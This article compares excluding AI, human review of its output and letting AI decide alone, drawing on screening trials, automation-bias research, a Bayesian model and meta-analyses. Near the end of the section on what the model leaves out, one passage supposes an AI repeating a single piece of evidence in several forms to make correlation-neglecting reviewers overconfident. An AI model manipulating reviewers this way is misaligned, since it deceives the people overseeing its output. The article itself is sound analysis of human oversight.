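# When excluding AI from a decision is safer than supervising its output

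## The choice between exclusion, human review and AI alone

Hospitals, courts, banks and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide things about people, such as whether a scan shows cancer, whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, or whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. Because AI systems make mistakes, an institution may keep AI out of a decision altogether (exclusion) or have a person accept or reject its output (human review). Regulators tend to favour human review, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how often they respond to worries about algorithms by requiring or encouraging a "human in the loop". An institution can also let the output take effect without a person approving each case (AI alone). This option belongs in the comparison because a reviewer can make decisions worse as well as better.

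### One mammogram, three arrangements

Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, compared radiologists without AI, radiologists with AI, and AI alone on the same 24,545 mammograms from six South Korean hospitals. A single radiologist there reads each mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the study, a breast specialist first read the scan without AI and recorded a judgement that nobody could change afterwards. The radiologist then saw the AI's marks on the image and its abnormality score, recorded a second judgement and decided on the recall. For AI alone, the researchers counted every scan that scored 10 or more as a recall. In a separate simulation, general radiologists, who do not specialise in breast imaging, read the same scans without AI and then with it.

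| Who decides | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Breast specialist without AI | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast specialist with AI | 140 | 1,113 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 |
| General radiologist without AI | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologist with AI | 120 | 1,690 |

A specialist first rated one woman's scan 2 on a seven-point scale, which meant no recall. After the AI gave the scan a score of 75, the specialist looked again, raised the rating to 4 and recalled her, and a biopsy found cancer. Had the AI been excluded, the cancer would have been found only through symptoms or at a later screening, because just one specialist reads each scan. AI alone would have caught this cancer, but with that arrangement nobody can correct the AI when it is wrong. Across the study, it would have recalled 435 more women than the unaided specialists did and found five more cancers. Specialists who saw the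 AI's output evidently dismissed most of its false alarms, since their recalls rose by only 13. But only with human review can a low AI score lead a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion of cancer.

For the specialists, review looks best. Their lead of 12 cancers over AI alone could be chance, but the difference in recalls is far too large to be. For the general radiologists, AI alone looks better than review, though only the reviewers differed and the software and scans were the same. With the AI's help, they found eight fewer cancers than the AI did alone, which could also be chance, and recalled 155 more women.

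The comparison has two limitations. The specialist always read without AI first, so part of the gain with AI may come from looking twice. Women also had confirmatory tests only if the specialist recalled them, so a cancer that the AI flagged and the specialist dismissed might not be counted, which would make AI alone look worse than it is.

### What counts as each arrangement

Exclusion means that the people who decide see no AI output on the case. A hospital that uses AI to book appointments or type up dictated notes still practises exclusion, because neither task helps determine whether a scan shows cancer. Summaries are harder to classify. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a system that supports a decision has already determined, step by step, which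 data matter. A judge who reads an AI summary of a case file reads the facts that the software selected, which is closer to review than to paperwork, even if the summary recommends nothing. Blanket exclusion means excluding AI from every decision of a certain kind, without judging case by case.

Human review requires a person with real power to reject the output before it takes effect. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls this "quasi-automation" and advises institutions whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated.

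Reviewers also differ in how much they can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with route-planning software. A driver may get one route to take or ignore, several routes to choose from, or a series of questions whose answers shape the route. All three count as human review, but they don't protect equally well, because a driver who sees only one route has to work out an alternative unaided before knowing that a better one exists.

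Some arrangements combine exclusion with human review. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The readings exclude AI, and review begins only at the meeting. Used this way, AI can raise a suspicion but cannot lead a reader to drop one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a related design, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a rule combines their answers.

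In what lawyers and engineers call "human on the loop", one person watches many automated decisions at once and steps in only when something looks wrong. This is a form of AI alone rather than human review, because each output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. How much protection the supervisor adds depends on what else they have to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency sets in when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

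Institutions can also mix these arrangements. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises a screening trial in which AI sorted scans into ten risk levels. The AI passed levels 1 to 7 as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that in a study of this kind of sorting, radiologists read only about a third of the scans, while cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. A single label for such a system would be misleading, because most women in it got AI alone.

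### Automation bias, justified trust and algorithm aversion

The protection human review offers depends on how the reviewer uses the AI's output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong instruction or warning without checking it or despite contradictory information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in an experiment with software that warns prescribers about dangerous orders. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software gave no alert, they missed prescribing errors that participants working without it caught.

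Omission errors are harder to guard against than wrong recommendations, which give the reviewer something to examine. When the system flags nothing, the reviewer can't tell from its output whether the case is safe or the system missed something.

A person can rely on a good system without being biased. Suppose an AI is right on 95 cases in 100 and a person working alone on 80. If nothing in the file shows which five the AI got wrong, the person does best to follow it every time, even though this means making some errors that a person working alone would have avoided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard from human-factors research that trust should match the aid's actual reliability. Reliance becomes a bias when evidence within reach contradicts the output and the person follows the output anyway or never looks at the evidence.

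In Skitka's experiment, students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced events reliably about 81% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Yet in most cases where the aid contradicted the gauges, they followed the aid. Excessive trust in the aid cannot explain this, which suggests that telling reviewers "the AI makes mistakes" may change their opinions more than their behaviour. The participants were undergraduates working for course credit, so the finding is only a warning about how professionals might behave.

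Researchers often measure the bias by recording a person's judgement, showing them the AI's output, and recording their judgement again. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, identifies the bias by cases in which a person gives up a correct first judgement for wrong advice. Counting these cases measures the harm caused by the advice itself. The count is little help in deciding whether review is worth having unless researchers compare it with the number of cases in which good advice corrected a wrong first judgement. It also leaves out reviewers who, in ordinary work, never form a first judgement.

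People also err by ignoring good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They often choose the human even after watching the algorithm do better. This aversion makes human review more like exclusion, because reviewers disregard the AI's output. With automation bias, review becomes more like using AI alone, except that the organisation also pays a reviewer and has a false sense that somebody checked the output.

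Making an AI more accurate does not settle whether to exclude it, have people review its output or let it decide alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a review of experiments that found more automation-bias errors among people whose aid was constantly accurate than among people whose aid varied in accuracy. Reviewers of a very good system see fewer errors but are apparently less prepared for each one.

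### What "safer" can mean

"Safer" most plainly means fewer errors on average, but Skitka's experiment shows how misleading that average can be. Students with the aid handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, against 84 for students without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed 2.4 on average, and the unaided students missed 0.2. The events in the simulation were all equally minor. If those six had been the ones that could bring down an aircraft, the aided students would have been a much more dangerous crew despite their better overall score.

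The same thing can happen with all three arrangements. In the invented figures below, an office decides 1,000 cases. An ordinary error delays a payment, and a severe one causes a family to lose its home. The last three columns give total harm when one severe error counts as much as 5, 10 or 20 ordinary ones.

| Arrangement | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | All errors | Harm at 5 | Harm at 10 | Harm at 20 |
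|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 100 | 2 | 102 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| Human review | 64 | 5 | 69 | 89 | 114 | 164 |
| AI alone | 40 | 8 | 48 | 80 | 120 | 200 |

AI alone makes fewer than half as many errors as exclusion, but four times as many severe ones. AI alone is the best choice if a severe error is less than 8 times as bad as an ordinary one, human review is best between 8 and 12 times, and exclusion is best above 12. The institution has to decide how much worse a severe error is, because accuracy figures can't determine that.

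Errors in real decisions vary in severity. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against a defendant by default. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have blocked the judgment. In 10% the court should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor could have fixed by amending the papers. A single error rate would count all of these equally. The audit also shows that decisions made without AI contain errors, since court attorneys had checked these cases by hand, at about four minutes each.

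Safety can also mean that errors are reversible. In principle, a court can undo a wrong judgment more easily than a surgeon can undo an operation, but someone has to notice the error, and defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in that court. Because hardly anyone appeals, a wrong judgment is likely to stand, and the creditor can take the defendant's wages.

Lastly, an institution may care whether one error repeats across thousands of cases. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, with disadvantaged students hit hardest. Teachers misjudge students too, but not all in the same way. Human review helps here only if reviewers depart from the output, because reviewers who defer to a faulty score repeat its error. However, a shared error leaves a pattern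 that an audit can find and a single correction can remove.

### Why a fair test needs all three

An institution that only compares people using AI with people working without it can learn whether the AI's advice helps, but not whether human review improves on AI alone. In the pooled experiments of *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone, but where researchers had also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

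Large field studies often omit one of these three arrangements. *PRAIM Studie* compared breast screening with and without AI among 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, but the study has no result for AI alone. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how difficult the scans were. To compare the arrangements fairly, researchers need to test them on the same cases or assign cases to them at random.

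*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, compared AI alone with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 screenings. When set to raise false alarms at the radiologists' rate, the AI found fewer of the cancers that screening had caught (1,156 against 1,252) but more of those that came to light only between screening rounds (117 against 39). Because the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers, a radiologist using the AI might do better than either alone. However, the study could not measure whether radiologists would accept the AI's correct flags and reject its wrong ones.

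The gaps arise partly because researchers who want to validate a tool compare it with people, while those who want to know whether it helps its users compare users with and without it. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, treats these as separate questions in the research on judges, and finds that much is still unknown about how judges respond to AI advice. Running AI alone on live cases also raises ethical and legal problems, so researchers usually run it on past records without acting on its output. That is easier, but the records hold only the outcomes that human decisions allowed. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if a judge released that defendant, much as the Korean hospitals could confirm a cancer only in a woman who had been recalled.

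## A model of when AI advice helps or harms, and the pooled experiments

Skitka's students, who missed events that unaided students caught, show that real people don't reason perfectly about advice. Someone who did would ignore worthless advice and copy advice that was better than their own judgement. They would still get some cases wrong, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Over many cases, though, their review of an AI's output would do at least as well as excluding the AI and at least as well as using the AI alone.

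Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain the discrepancy by splitting the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from advice = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information is what a perfect reasoner with the same knowledge as the person would gain from seeing the output. The loss from misuse is what the person loses by combining their knowledge with the output differently from that reasoner. Neither quantity can be negative, so advice does harm exactly when the loss from misuse exceeds the value of the new information. This holds for squared error and a family of similar scores, whatever form the misuse takes. Both quantities can rise together, since people may misuse an informative AI more badly than a useless one.

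### Correlation neglect

Amin and colleagues study one kind of misuse in detail, correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence, and so counting that evidence twice. They cite experiments on how people form beliefs and make financial decisions, and one with radiologists, as evidence that people do this.

In one of their examples, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83.1%, which may well justify treatment. But if the AI works from the same test result as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients, its agreement adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who ignores this correlation still believes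 the chance is 83.1% and treats about 14 healthy people for every sick one.

Most real cases lie between these two extremes. In the model, each judgement rests on many small pieces of evidence, and overlap is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work. If a better AI draws more pieces from the same pool, the proportion already known to the person stays roughly constant, so the AI's quality can rise without changing overlap much. They acknowledge that this fails when an AI gains access to a new kind of data or when people change what they pay attention to.

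### The three losses and the thresholds between them

The person in the model estimates a number, such as a risk or a sum of money, and the loss is the average squared error. Precision measures a source's quality and equals 1 divided by the variance of the source's errors, so doubling it halves the average squared error. Let P be the precision of the prior (what anyone would guess before looking at the case), D the precision of the decision-maker's own evidence, A the precision of the AI's evidence, r the overlap, and T = P + D + A.

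| Who decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1/(P + D) |
| Person with AI, neglecting correlation | 1/T + 2rA/T² |
| AI alone | 1/(P + A) |

For the person with AI, the loss would be 1/T if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, as they believe. Overlap adds 2rA/T² to that loss, partly because repeated evidence is less informative to anyone and partly because this person counts it twice.

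Requiring the assisted person's loss to be smaller than the unaided person's, and cancelling terms, leaves a short condition. Advice helps if

A > (P + D)(2r − 1).

When overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and even a very weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. Above one half, the AI has to reach a minimum quality before it does any good, and the minimum rises with overlap. The same comparison between the assisted person and the AI gives a messier threshold. AI alone beats the assisted person if

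A > [D − 2rP + √((D − 2rP)² + 8rD(P + D))] / 4r.

This second threshold falls as overlap rises. When the AI already has more of the person's evidence, the person has less to add, and their double counting outweighs that contribution sooner.

As an AI improves, the best way to use it depends on overlap. If overlap is below one half, human review is best at first and AI alone is best later, except that with no overlap the assisted person always outperforms the AI. If overlap is between one half and 1/2 + D/(2(P + D)), exclusion is best while the AI is weak, then review, then AI alone. Above that range, review is never best, and the best choice switches from exclusion to AI alone when the AI becomes more precise than the person.

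Suppose the prior and the person's evidence both have a precision of 1. The middle range then runs from an overlap of 0.5 to 0.75. At an overlap of 0.6, advice starts to help when the AI's precision passes 0.4, and relying on the AI alone becomes best at about 1.21. The table gives the losses at four points, with a perfect reasoner for comparison.

| Overlap | AI precision | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Perfect reasoner with AI |
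|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.556 | 0.459 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 0.417 | 0.408 |
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.476 | 0.472 |

At an AI precision of 0.2, the person in effect has 25 equally good pieces of evidence and the AI has five, three of which the person already knew. A perfect reasoner would use the two new pieces to cut the loss by 0.0085. The real person also counts the three familiar pieces twice, which adds 0.0126 to the loss and leaves them slightly worse off than without the AI.

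At an overlap of 0.85 and an AI precision of 1.1, review is the worst of the three arrangements. The AI is a little better than the person but provides hardly any information the person lacks, so a person who combines the two does worse than either alone. At this overlap, review is worst at every AI precision from about 0.90 up to 1.18. At 1.18, the AI would have all the information the person has.

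The harm from correlation neglect is modest, however. The formulas imply that it can raise the person's loss by at most an eighth, even with total overlap, because the person in the model weights the AI's advice exactly as its precision would warrant if it were independent. An institution that excludes AI only because its staff might double-count evidence may be giving up a larger gain to avoid a small loss. Much bigger losses, like those of Skitka's students on the events their aid failed to announce, must come from other kinds of misuse, such as not looking at the evidence at all.

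### Yes-or-no decisions and distrust of AI

Many institutional decisions are yes-or-no choices. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adapt the model to such decisions, assuming that both answers are equally likely beforehand. A weak AI with high overlap can still do harm, but review is never the worst of the three. People who double-count evidence become overconfident, and squared error penalises them for moving their estimate too far, whereas a yes-or-no answer counts the same however confident they are. The finding that review can come last therefore matters more to an office that sets sums or risk scores than to one that approves or refuses applications.

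Kong and colleagues also model people who give the AI's evidence less weight than it deserves. A weak AI starts to harm a person who fully trusts it and ignores all correlation at an overlap of 0.5. If the person gives it half the proper weight, the harm starts at 0.75, because counting evidence twice does less damage when it gets less weight. But distrust also makes people underuse good advice, so AI alone overtakes the assisted person sooner.

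To measure how real people use AI advice, they analysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but they gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight it deserved. Overlap was low, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. By subject, it was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how aware the workers were of the overlap.

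With this much distrust, a weak AI would start to do harm only at an overlap of about 0.86, so the experiment was far from the conditions in which excluding the AI is better. Using the AI alone, however, did better than having workers review its answers. GPT-4o by itself got 88.4% right, against 85.1% for workers who saw its answers. When the two disagreed, the workers chose GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked the likelier answer from the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and got 87.7% right, still no better than the AI alone.

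With Llama, workers and AI together did about as well as the AI alone (79.5% and 78.7%), and the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read and judge the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not. This is some evidence that review helps when the AI is mediocre. But crowd workers answering exam questions know much less than a modern language model and share little of its evidence. Two readers of the same X-ray share far more evidence, so there is no good reason to assume that a specialist's overlap with an AI is near 0.1.

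### The break-even error rate

Few institutions can measure precision or overlap. A cruder calculation needs only a record of how people decide with and without advice. Let g be the accuracy that people gain when the advice is right, and h the accuracy that they lose when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, showing its advice changes average accuracy by

(1 − e)g − eh.

This is zero at the break-even error rate, e = g/(g + h). If the AI errs more often than that, people do better on average without its advice.

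Suppose right advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The break-even error rate is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, so an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases still helps on average.

The errors that wrong advice causes may be worse than those that right advice prevents. If they are w times as bad, the break-even rate becomes g/(g + wh). In the example, it drops from 25% to about 6% when w is 5, and to about 3% when w is 10. In a screening programme, w would be high if the AI's mistakes led radiologists to miss cancers while its correct advice mostly spared women needless recalls.

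The same figures can show when to let the AI decide alone. If people in the example are right 80% of the time unaided, both on the cases the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong, then with equal harms the best choice depends on the AI's error rate as follows:

| AI error rate | Most accurate arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | AI alone |
| About 17% to 25% | Human review |
| Above 25% | Exclusion |

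Review works best only in a fairly narrow range here. If people were better at rejecting wrong advice, h would be smaller and the range would be wider.

An institution has to measure g and h under its own conditions, since neither is a fixed trait of its staff. People who work with a reliable AI may check it less, which raises h and lowers the AI error rate they can tolerate. h also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong, because wrong advice can't reduce accuracy on a case the person would have gotten wrong anyway. If an experimenter inserts wrong advice on easy cases, h will be larger than it would be with the AI's natural mistakes.

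Kong and colleagues make a related distinction between exploitable cases, where the person is wrong and the AI right, and dangerous cases, where the person is right and the AI wrong. Exploitable cases outnumber dangerous ones whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. If a reviewer sides with the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, without knowing which of its answers are good, the reviewer's accuracy on a yes-or-no question always falls between the person's and the AI's. To beat both, which researchers call complementarity, a reviewer has to accept good advice more readily than bad.

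### What the pooled experiments found

The largest body of evidence on complementarity is the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pools 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers selected from 5,126 screened. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly about human review.

The experiments used different measures of performance, so the researchers converted each result to a standardised effect size called Hedges' g, which is unrelated to the g in the break-even formula. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores in an experiment typically vary by 10 percentage points, an effect of −0.23 means doing 2.3 points worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one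 and 0.8 a large one.

| People with AI compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did considerably better with AI than without it. This counts against exclusion, and it means the harm that Amin and colleagues' model allows for cannot have been the usual outcome. The estimated gain is probably somewhat too high, because statistical tests found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. The same tests found no such signs for the −0.23 estimate.

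People working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, but the result depended heavily on which was stronger. The combination outperformed either alone when people were stronger, but when AI was stronger it did worse than AI alone, though still much better than people alone (+0.74). For these tasks, an institution that cared only about average performance should have preferred human review of the AI's output when its staff were better than the AI, and AI alone when they were worse. Excluding AI was not the best option on average in either group.

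A set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues single out, illustrates the split. Each task used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI. They could have reached 69% by siding with the AI in a random 78% of disagreements, so the result doesn't suggest that they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. They could not have reached 90% by siding with the AI at random, because that is higher than either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This seems plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

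The pattern broadly agrees with the Amin model, in which AI alone eventually outperforms review as the AI improves. The support is weak because the meta-analysis doesn't measure overlap, and distrust of the advice or inability to judge it would produce the same split. In the model, review should also remain best for a while after the AI becomes better than the person, at least when overlap is low or moderate. An average over all the experiments with a stronger AI can't show whether that happened.

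Task type also mattered. When participants chose among set options, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, the effect was positive (+0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, which weakens the case for adding explanations to make review safe.

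Institutions can draw only limited conclusions from these averages. Nearly 98% of the variation in the −0.23 result came from something other than sampling error, so individual experiments landed far from the average in both directions. The experiments are also old for this field, having appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of them predate the leading language models and that many used simple classifiers. The split by whether the human or the AI was stronger will probably hold up longer than the overall average, which depends on how often the AI was stronger in the tasks researchers chose. The experiments don't show whether current systems have passed the thresholds in real work.

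### Limits on human-AI teams

Even ideal use of AI does not always make a human-AI team better than both of its members. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates two results that Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022 for teams whose error on each type of case is a weighted average of the person's and the AI's. Such a team cannot outperform both members if one of them does at least as well as the other on every type of case, or if neither member's error rate varies by type. To outperform both, the team needs some types of case on which the person is better and others on which the AI is better, and it needs to give more weight to the better member on each.

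Recognising those cases is hard. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider parties who are perfectly calibrated, meaning that when they put the chance of yes at 60%, the answer is yes 60% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. The result covers both averaging the probabilities and following whoever is more confident.

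Here is an invented set of 24 cases where this happens. In six of them the right answer is yes, and one party puts the chance of yes at 60% while the other puts it at 30%. In the other 18 the right answer is no, and one party is certain of it, while the other puts the chance of yes at 60% in four cases and 30% in fourteen. The parties take each role equally often in each of these three groups. Both are calibrated, and each would get 19 cases right alone. Following the more confident party gets all six yes cases wrong and the other 18 right, and so does averaging their estimates. Someone who had studied how the two behave together would notice that the answer is yes whenever neither is certain, and would get all 24 right.

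An institution that introduces review without recording how the person and the AI perform on the same cases is relying on its reviewers to guess when to defer. The one safe way to use a second opinion under the theorem is to let one party decide and the other overrule it only when certain. In the Los Angeles debt cases, a claim filed after the legal deadline would justify overruling, provided the dates are beyond doubt. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because that confidence may be misplaced in the very cases where the parties disagree.

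Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a rational person can guarantee without knowing how good the AI is. If the person knew, any new information in the AI's output would be useful. Without that knowledge, the person can still be sure of a gain if the AI has some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to coincide, a guaranteed gain requires

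shared error < (AI's minimum relationship to the truth) × (share of noise in the person's judgement),

where both the shared error and the relationship to the truth are covariances, which measure how far two quantities move together. If a fifth of the variation in a person's judgement is noise, the shared error must be less than a fifth of what the person can safely assume about the AI. A good decision-maker therefore has little room for a guaranteed gain. A poor one with a strong AI has more, but that is also the situation in which AI alone looks attractive.

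Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 in forecasts of real-world events, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and 0.22 in predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. They tried several prompts meant to make the AI think differently from people, but only one made the correlation negative, and only on one of the two tasks. These results are much less encouraging than the low overlaps in ChatBench. How much evidence or error people share with an AI evidently varies a great deal from task to task, so an institution can't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment.

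In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a critical level of correlation between a person's errors and an AI's. Above that level, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. The simple formula for the level applies only when both are barely better than chance, so a hospital or court could not use it to set a limit. The result also doesn't cover discussion between the person and the AI, which may produce an answer neither started with.

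### What the model leaves out

The Amin model minimises average squared error, which penalises large misestimates more than small ones but doesn't account for how severe their consequences are. The meta-analysis doesn't account for severity either, since it pools whatever performance measure each experiment used. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where rare errors have extremely severe consequences, it may be right to involve people even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that people reduce the number of those errors. An effect of +0.64 can't show whether AI advice makes such errors rarer or more common.

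The model also treats the person as fixed, but people can learn when an AI is reliable if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback. A typical study was one session of about 30 trials with no practice. Without feedback, people with AI tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.17), and with feedback slightly better (+0.12), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it).

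The positive figure rests on only 24 effects. No study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that provided feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the meta-analysis probably understates what trained reviewers could achieve in a job with quick, reliable feedback. Courts and screening programmes provide much less of this feedback, because wrong decisions there can stay hidden for years or forever.

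Lastly, the model assumes that the AI's evidence is the truth plus random error, and that the person knows how large that error tends to be. Real systems can be wrong in the same direction on a whole class of cases, as the Ofqual algorithm was, and their users may not know how reliable they are on the case at hand. Somebody may also have built or altered a system to mislead. Amin and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Levy and colleagues (2022) that a persuader can fully exploit correlation neglect to manipulate what people believe. An AI that presented one piece of evidence in several forms, as if each were separate confirmation, could make a reviewer with this bias more confident with every repetition.

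## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

How much AI error an institution can tolerate depends partly on how much accuracy people lose when the advice is wrong. Ordinary work rarely shows this, because errors may be uncommon and nobody knows at the time which outputs contain them. Researchers therefore choose cases whose answers they already know, give participants wrong advice on some of them, and count how many people follow it. Some researchers write the wrong advice themselves, while others use cases that a real system got wrong. Either way, they decide how often participants see an error, so the results show how people react to wrong advice but not how often they would get it at work.

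The method began in aviation research. In a flight simulation that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, the experimenters chose in advance which events an automated aid would miss and when it would contradict the gauges. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) used the same method in breast imaging, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. With each scan they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

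| Radiologists | Ratings correct with right suggestion | Ratings correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans with no suggestion.

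### A trial with AI-trained physicians

One obvious response to wrong AI advice is to train people to distrust it. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional references. Half had the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which advice anyone had received, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

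Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's top diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 points. The advice contained errors in only half of that group's cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants did so. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from the errors, and it is unknown whether it helped at all, because the trial had no untrained group.

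The trial also cannot show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registry entry, gives its aim as measuring automation bias, and the design suits that aim. Deciding whether to exclude AI, however, requires a comparison with people working alone. The break-even error rate depends on how much correct advice improves their performance and how much wrong advice worsens it, and comparing correct advice with wrong advice gives only the sum of those two effects.

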